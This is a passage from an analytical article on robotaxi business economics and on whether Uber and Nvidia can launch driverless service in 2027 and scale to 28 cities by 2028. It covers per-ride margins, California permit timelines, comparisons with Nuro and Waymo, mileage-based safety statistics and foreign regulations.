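Waymo's average income per ride may be well below $19.69. The Next Web reports 500,000 rides a week and an estimated $350 million in annual revenue, or about $13.50 a ride. The revenue estimate may be out of date, or Waymo's passengers may pay less than the prices Obi collected. If $13.50 is right, a Californian ride that costs $11.70 to provide leaves Waymo less than $2 for software development.

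### One $20 fare under three arrangements

Suppose a passenger pays $20 for a 4.25-mile ride, and the car drives as many empty miles as Waymo's did in California in the third quarter. The money would be divided roughly like this:

| | Waymo, own app | Tesla Cybercab | Uber–Nvidia plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Uber's share | None | None | $5 |
| Cost of the car and of running it | $11.70 | $4.00–7.30 | $6.10–11.70 |
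| Left over | $8.30 | $12.70–16.00 | $3.30–8.90 |
| Who receives what is left | Waymo | Tesla | Nvidia and the fleet owner |

Waymo keeps the whole fare when a passenger books through its own app. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* puts Waymo's contribution margin, the part of the fare left after the direct costs of a ride, at roughly 60%. That would be $12 on the fare used here, more than in the table, probably because Sacra leaves out the cost of buying the car. Waymo also has to pay for thousands of cars before they earn anything. It raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026, and in October it borrowed for the first time, taking a $5 billion loan, according to Kunde's *Robotaxis* (2026).

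Tesla has the most left over in the table only because we used Waymo's price for it. At its Austin price of about $9, Tesla would have between $1.70 and $5.00 left. It has not published its share of empty miles, which could be higher than Waymo's while its fleet is new.

Under the Uber–Nvidia plan, Uber would keep an estimated $5 of a $20 fare, based on its third-quarter revenue, which was 25% of what customers spent. That figure includes deliveries, and Uber may accept a different share from robotaxis. Gridwise found that the typical platform fee in San Francisco had fallen to $1.64. By that measure, Uber and Lyft keep about 10% of a human-driven fare there. Uber also has to pay its own costs out of its share. Its adjusted operating profit was 3.9% of customer spending, according to secwatch.observer, which would be 78 cents of a $20 fare.

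The carmaker earns money when it sells the car. For a $75,000 car, about $2.30 of each fare goes toward the purchase price, and part of that pays for Nvidia's computer. Adding the Ojai's running costs from Live in the Future gives the low estimate of $6.10 per ride. The high estimate uses Morgan Stanley's cost for Waymo, in case the first Hyperion cars are no cheaper to operate than Waymo's.

Nvidia's fee for the driving software is unknown. It could be a price per car, a charge per mile or a percentage of the fare. Whatever the form, Nvidia and the fleet owner would have to share $3.30 to $8.90 a ride, and the fleet owner needs a return on what it spent on the cars.

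That looks workable at $20. Uber already gives most of a fare to the human driver, who supplies the car and pays for its energy. The plan would divide the driver's share among companies. But if Tesla brought its Austin price to Los Angeles and Uber had to match it, Uber would take $2.25 of a $9 fare and the car would cost at least $6.10, leaving at most about 65 cents for Nvidia and the fleet owner. Waymo would also lose money at that price unless its costs fell, but it would not have to persuade three other companies to continue.

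### Does Uber keep the cars busy enough?

A robotaxi owner who gives Uber a quarter of every fare needs a third more rides to bring in the same money. If a Waymo gives 24 rides a day through its own app, a similar car on Uber's app would need 32. The extra rides also add energy and cleaning costs, so even 32 would leave the owner slightly worse off. But an owner who joins Uber avoids much of the expense of running a separate app.

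Khosrowshahi says robotaxis on Uber often give from the mid-20s to the low 30s of rides a day, so the best of them just about reach the 32 that an owner would need to match a Waymo car giving 24. But Waymo's Californian cars averaged at most 24. Across the country, its roughly 4,000 cars gave about 18 rides a day each, which an owner could match with 24 through Uber. These numbers make Uber's claim that it can earn its share plausible.

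The comparison probably makes Uber look better than it should, because its robotaxi fleets are still small. Herger lists more than 300 Waymos in Austin and more than 200 in Atlanta, far fewer than in San Francisco or Los Angeles. A few hundred cars can stay busy with a city's most convenient rides and leave the rest to human drivers. A fleet of several thousand would have more quiet hours and long empty trips. Outsiders also can't tell whether more rides per day mean less waste unless Uber publishes its empty miles.

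Waymo has offered rides through both Uber and its own app, and is moving towards its own app. Sacra reports that Waymo wants a more predictable experience for people who specifically want a robotaxi, which is a reason to control the app even if Uber fills the cars well. Nvidia has no existing riders to bring to a new app, so Uber's share is easier to justify for Nvidia's cars than for Waymo's.

The four companies also don't need to earn equal profits. Once Nvidia has written the software, an extra ride costs it very little. Sacra puts the gross margin of Applied Intuition, which sells driving software to carmakers, at about 80%. Nvidia has also already earned money on the computer, so it could accept a low software fee to win customers.

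Profits may be thin for everyone at first. Morgan Stanley's *Robotaxis Enter the Fast Lane* (2026) forecasts that the industry will break even by 2028, when a typical robotaxi could earn about 10% on each ride, or $2 on a $20 fare. Waymo would keep all of that profit on rides booked through its own app, while a fleet owner in the Uber–Nvidia plan might have to share it.

The fleet owner has the weakest position of the four because it has to pay for its cars even when they sit idle. If Uber takes a percentage of each fare, it earns something from every ride, and the carmaker is paid once it sells the car. If Uber has to buy the cars itself, its 25% share will have to help pay for them.

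## Can Uber and Nvidia start in 2027 and reach 28 cities by 2028?

As of early December 2026, Uber and Nvidia have at most seven months left to open in Los Angeles and San Francisco on time. They have published very little about their preparations since March.

### Progress since March 2026

| What the plan needs | What the companies or regulators have published |
|---|---|
| Data-collection cars in the first two cities | Nothing |
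| A car model | None named for the plan; a Mercedes S-Class is the nearest candidate |
| DMV permit to test with a safety driver | Nvidia holds one |
| DMV permit to test driverless cars | Nvidia does not hold one |
| A fleet owner and operator | Nothing |
| Dates | Nvidia repeated the 2028 goal in September, without the 2027 date |

Data collection may have started without an announcement. A person can drive a car fitted with cameras around Los Angeles without a self-driving permit, so the state's records would not show it. In its September blog post, NVIDIA wrote that it was building a "robotaxi AI data factory" with Uber to pick out rare situations from fleet recordings, but it did not give a city, a number of cars or a distance.

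The partners have not named a launch city for the S-Class. Stellantis is also preparing vehicles for Nvidia's full software, according to The Robot Report, but they will arrive too late for the first two cities.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) already listed Nvidia among the companies allowed to test with a safety driver, and Nvidia held the same permit in October 2026. It is not among the six companies that may test driverless cars in the state, which are Waymo, Zoox, WeRide, Tensor, AutoMo and Nuro (Faisal, *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, 2026).

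A carmaker could apply for a permit in Nvidia's place. Mercedes held a DMV deployment permit in March 2025, but it covered only daytime freeway driving at up to 40 miles an hour, so a city robotaxi would need a new permit.

Nvidia's September post did not mention the 2027 date, but that is weak evidence of a delay, since the post gave each of its dozens of partners only a line or two. Still, neither company has published anything since March that makes the date more likely.

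### Two ways to meet the 2027 date

The companies promised only to "launch" in the first half of 2027, and a service with safety operators would count as a launch. In January 2026, two months before the announcement, a headline in The Nightly described Nvidia's 2027 plan as a test (*Nvidia plans to test a robotaxi service in 2027 in self-driving push*).

A launch with operators is feasible because Nvidia has the DMV permit it needs and the CPUC can issue the matching permit quickly. Nuro applied for that permit on 9 April 2026, and the CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2026) is dated 7 May, four weeks later. If the partners have suitable cars by the spring, they could carry passengers by June, though they could not charge fares.

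Paid driverless rides by June 2027 look close to impossible. The last step is the CPUC's review of a formal request, and CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* (2026) gives dates for the first two requests. Cruise filed on 5 November 2021 and received approval on 2 June 2022, nearly seven months later. Waymo filed in December 2022 and began charging in August 2023. If the review took as long as Cruise's, a company would have had to file by 3 December 2026 to charge for driverless rides on 30 June 2027. Before filing, it would also have had to complete 50,000 miles of driverless testing and then get a DMV deployment permit. Nvidia had no permit to begin that testing.

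A middle option is to offer free driverless rides, which California allows under a pilot permit. Nvidia could in theory do this by June, but it would have to remove the safety operators within a few months, and other companies have needed much longer.

### Nuro's eighteen months

The closest comparison is Uber's programme with Nuro and Lucid. It uses Nvidia's computer, runs on Uber's app and is due to open in one of the same two areas.

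Lucid, Nuro and Uber announced their robotaxi in July 2025 and planned to launch it in a large American city in 2026. Lucid delivered the first test cars in September. People were still driving them by hand in late October, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing* (Chowdhry, 2026) reported that Nuro's software took over the driving in December, with safety operators in the cars, and that in January 2026 the partners still expected to open the service later that year.

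In April, Uber employees began ordering the cars through the app, with operators aboard. The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* reports that these trips especially tested pickups and drop-offs, which are among the hardest parts of the job. Nuro also received its driverless testing permit that month. The permit covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, day and night, at up to 45 miles an hour, according to Electrek (2026).

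Nuro then waited seven months before using the permit on public roads. It first tested the software in large-scale simulation and ran driverless cars on a closed course in Las Vegas, where it staged encounters with pedestrians and with drivers who ignored the right of way. On 24 November it announced driverless tests in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. More than 100 cars are taking part, with newer hardware and software than in the earlier phase, according to Kothari in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*.

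GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reported that employees will take the first driverless rides and that the public launch has moved to the first quarter of 2027. As recently as June, the partners planned to launch in 2026. Houston is to follow later in 2027.

Even the new date looks tight if riders are to pay, as Kothari expects. Nuro started driverless road tests of this car about four months before the quarter ends, and the CPUC alone took seven or eight months on each of its first two requests. Unless the agencies move much faster, the first public rides will probably be free, or the launch will be delayed again.

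Nuro had several advantages that Nvidia lacks. By March 2025 it had California's permission to run small driverless delivery vehicles, and the approved area for one of them included all four cities where it is now testing the Lucids. It also had a named car model and a commitment from Uber for at least 35,000 of the cars. Uber will own and operate the fleet, and Faisal puts Uber's investment at $500 million in Lucid and nearly $500 million in Nuro. Even so, Nuro needed almost a year of testing with operators in the cars before it took the operators out.

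If Nvidia starts testing its robotaxi with safety drivers in Los Angeles in January 2027 and matches Nuro's pace, it will start driverless tests there in December 2027 and public driverless rides in 2028. Nvidia may be quicker, since it has been able to test with safety drivers in California since at least March 2025.

### Waymo's first city and its latest

Waymo took far longer at first and is now quicker than Nuro:

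| Programme | First cars with people at the wheel | Driverless rides for the public | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix suburbs | April 2017, already with selected riders | October 2020 | 3½ years |
| Tesla, Austin | June 2025, already with invited riders | January 2026 | 7 months |
| Waymo, Denver | September 2025 | September 2026 | 12 months |
| Waymo, Tampa | November 2025 | September 2026 | 10 months |
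| Nuro and Lucid, Bay Area | September 2025 | First quarter of 2027, planned | 16–18 months |

The starting points differ. Waymo and Tesla both tested in their first cities before taking passengers, so their actual times were longer than the table shows.

Waymo received California's permission to test without a driver in October 2018, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo fully driverless car permit california dmv* (2018). It did not offer driverless rides to the public in San Francisco until 2022. Part of that delay occurred because the state had to write the rules for passenger service, so Nuro and Nvidia can follow a process that already exists.

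Waymo's launches in Denver and Tampa are the better guide to how long later cities in the Uber–Nvidia plan might take. Waymo had already driven more than 100 million driverless miles elsewhere, but still spent most of a year in each city before opening service.

### One new city every three weeks

If Los Angeles and San Francisco open on 30 June 2027 and "by 2028" means by the end of 2028, Uber and Nvidia will have 18 months to add the other 26 cities, or one every three weeks. If it means by the start of 2028, they will need to add one a week.

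Waymo opened nine new markets in 2026 through early December, about one every five weeks. That was its fastest year, and it already had about 4,000 cars and six years of public driverless service. Uber and Nvidia would have to open markets almost twice as fast with their first product.

They would also have to prepare many cities at once. If each city takes a year, as Denver did, and a new one opens every three weeks, about 17 would be in preparation at any time. With 20 test cars in each, they would need 340 cars, each with an operator on every shift. Preparation in the last city would have to start by the end of 2027, before anyone knew much about how the first two had gone.

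The calculation also depends on what the companies mean by opening a city. If driverless service in Los Angeles starts at the end of March 2028, which would be roughly Nuro's pace, they would have nine months left in 2028 to open the other 26 cities, or one every ten or eleven days.

The strongest argument for a faster rollout is that Nvidia is trying to build a more general driver than Waymo's, one that needs no detailed street maps. If that driver can learn in one American city and handle most situations in the next, the only local work left is checking unusual junctions, signs and driving habits. Nvidia can also vary recorded scenes with Cosmos, its family of video-generating models. Nvidia says developers can turn thousands of real difficult cases into millions of combinations of traffic, weather and behaviour.

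Tesla, which also doesn't use detailed maps, provides some evidence that this can work. Its driverless service grew from three areas in May 2026 to eight in November, also about one new area every five weeks. But all eight are in Texas or Florida, where the rules are light, and some had very few cars.

Using many carmakers could also help, because Mercedes, Stellantis and others can prepare vehicles at the same time, and no single factory has to supply every continent. But each new model adds work. In the Lucid, according to GeekRadar, Nuro's software requests a rate of deceleration, and the car divides the braking between its electric motors and hydraulic brakes. Sensors report the available braking force. Every carmaker has to build a similar connection between the software and the car and prove that it works when a part fails. Cameras mounted at a different height also give the driving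 model a different view of the road.

Cruise tried to expand quickly in 2023. That October, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and within days the company stopped driverless service in every city. The CPUC still lists one of Cruise's permits as suspended. Nvidia's fleets would share software across cities, as Cruise's did, so a serious fault in one city could halt service in the others.

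Uber and Nvidia could reach 28 cities more easily by launching small fleets. They set no minimum fleet size, so ten driverless cars in one district could count as a city, and 280 cars would be enough for all 28. The software would still have to work without an operator in 28 places, but meeting the target this way would be little evidence of whether the business could compete with Waymo.

### How many miles show that the software is safe?

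Deaths are the outcome that matters most, and they are too rare to measure in a new fleet. American roads have about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives *n* miles and nobody dies. If its true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of such a clean record is *e*^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so with 95% confidence:

*highest plausible death rate* = 3 ÷ *n*

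The limit falls to 1.2 per 100 million when *n* reaches 250 million miles, a distance Waymo passed in the second quarter of 2026. All the companies with California testing permits together drove a little over nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). At that rate, they would need almost 28 years to reach 250 million miles.

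The test is also hard to pass, even for a fleet much safer than human drivers. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have a little over a 50% chance of passing. One death, regardless of who caused it, raises the required distance to about 395 million miles.

The number of miles needed also depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. With the IIHS figure of one fatal crash every 45 million miles, 135 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

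More common crashes give an answer much sooner. The table applies the same formula to the human rates that Waymo uses, for a fleet of 300 cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with none | Time for 300 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million | 16 years |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 11 months |
| Airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 6 weeks |
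| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 3 weeks |

Any real fleet will eventually have an injury crash, but it can still show that it has fewer per mile than human drivers. A fleet with Waymo's injury crash rate could probably show this after about two million miles, or seven weeks of driving for 300 cars.

So Uber and Nvidia could have useful safety figures within months of a real driverless launch, but those figures would not settle the risk of death. Software can be excellent at avoiding ordinary collisions at junctions and still have a rare fatal fault, such as driving into a closed freeway lane where people are working. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same over all the miles, whereas Nvidia will keep changing the software and adding cities. A safety record from Los Angeles is limited evidence of how the cars would perform on a snowy night in another country.

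California's minimum of 50,000 driverless miles is far too low to show any of this. Even if a company had no injury crashes over that distance, its true rate could still be 60 per million miles, 16 times the human rate. The safety case therefore has to rely mostly on other evidence.

Simulation can supply part of it, because a fleet's crash rate is a sum over situations:

*crashes per mile* = sum of (*how often a situation occurs per mile* × *chance of a crash when it does*)

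If a child runs out in front of a robotaxi once every 100,000 miles, engineers can simulate 10,000 versions of the scene with different speeds, distances and light. If the car hits the child in ten of them, its chance of a crash each time is one in 1,000, or one such crash every 100 million miles. Measuring that rate on the road would take hundreds of millions of miles, and several children would be injured.

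The simulator gives only the second number in each product. Engineers still need road data to learn how often children run into the road, and they can't simulate a situation that nobody has thought of or recorded. A million variations of 1,000 recordings also contain much less information than a million separate events. And if the simulated pictures or pedestrians are unrealistic, all 10,000 results may share the same error. Engineers can check for this by using the simulator to predict how many common, minor collisions the fleet will have, then comparing the prediction with the fleet's actual record.

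### The rules in other states and countries

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle, and each state decides who or what may drive it. No federal agency licenses robotaxi services, and a car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals doesn't need the exemption that may be a problem for Tesla's Cybercab. Federal law should therefore be a minor obstacle for a Hyperion version of an existing car.

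The ban on Chinese cars with self-driving software limits the choice of carmaker, because it would keep BYD and Geely, two of Nvidia's Hyperion partners, out of American cities. They could supply fleets elsewhere.

Uber and Nvidia chose to start in a state with one of the country's longest permit processes. Launches in later American cities could go faster, especially in Texas and Florida, where Waymo and Tesla have both expanded. Other states are more restrictive, and in early 2026 New York State still did not allow driverless taxis in New York City.

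Uber and Nvidia have not named any foreign cities for the plan. Uber has named several for programmes that use other software, and those are the most likely places for Nvidia to launch next.

Munich is one of the planned cities, and Germany has had a Level 4 law since 2021. Under that law, the federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, state authorities approve the area where it will run, and the operator must have a qualified person supervising remotely who can switch the system off. The European Union added its own approval for fully automated vehicles in 2022, but as first adopted it covered only small series of up to 1,500 cars of a type per year. That limit is high enough for a first city but too low for a fleet on Waymo's scale. In June 2026 Uber and Autobrains had still not named a carmaker for their Munich programme, according to NVIDIA.

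In London, Uber is working with Wayve. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot services before then. If that date holds, a company that wants to run a permanent driverless service in London by the end of 2028 will have little more than a year to win approval under the new rules.

Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023. Operators need a permit from each prefecture's public safety commission, which consults the local mayor. Uber, Wayve and Nissan planned a pilot in Tokyo for late 2026. In Taiwan, Foxconn intends to open a robotaxi service on Nvidia's Hyperion in 2028, and Kaohsiung will be one of the early cities. The service will begin with routes between airports and city centres, which is much easier than driving anywhere in Los Angeles. Uber sold its business in mainland China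 in 2016, so its plan with Nvidia is unlikely to include the cities where Chinese companies have built Asia's largest robotaxi services.

A California permit has no legal force in any of these countries. Uber and Nvidia can reuse much of the engineering evidence, but they will need a new application and local tests in each country. Traffic also drives on the left in Britain, Japan and Australia, so the software must handle junctions, roundabouts and lane changes in mirror image.
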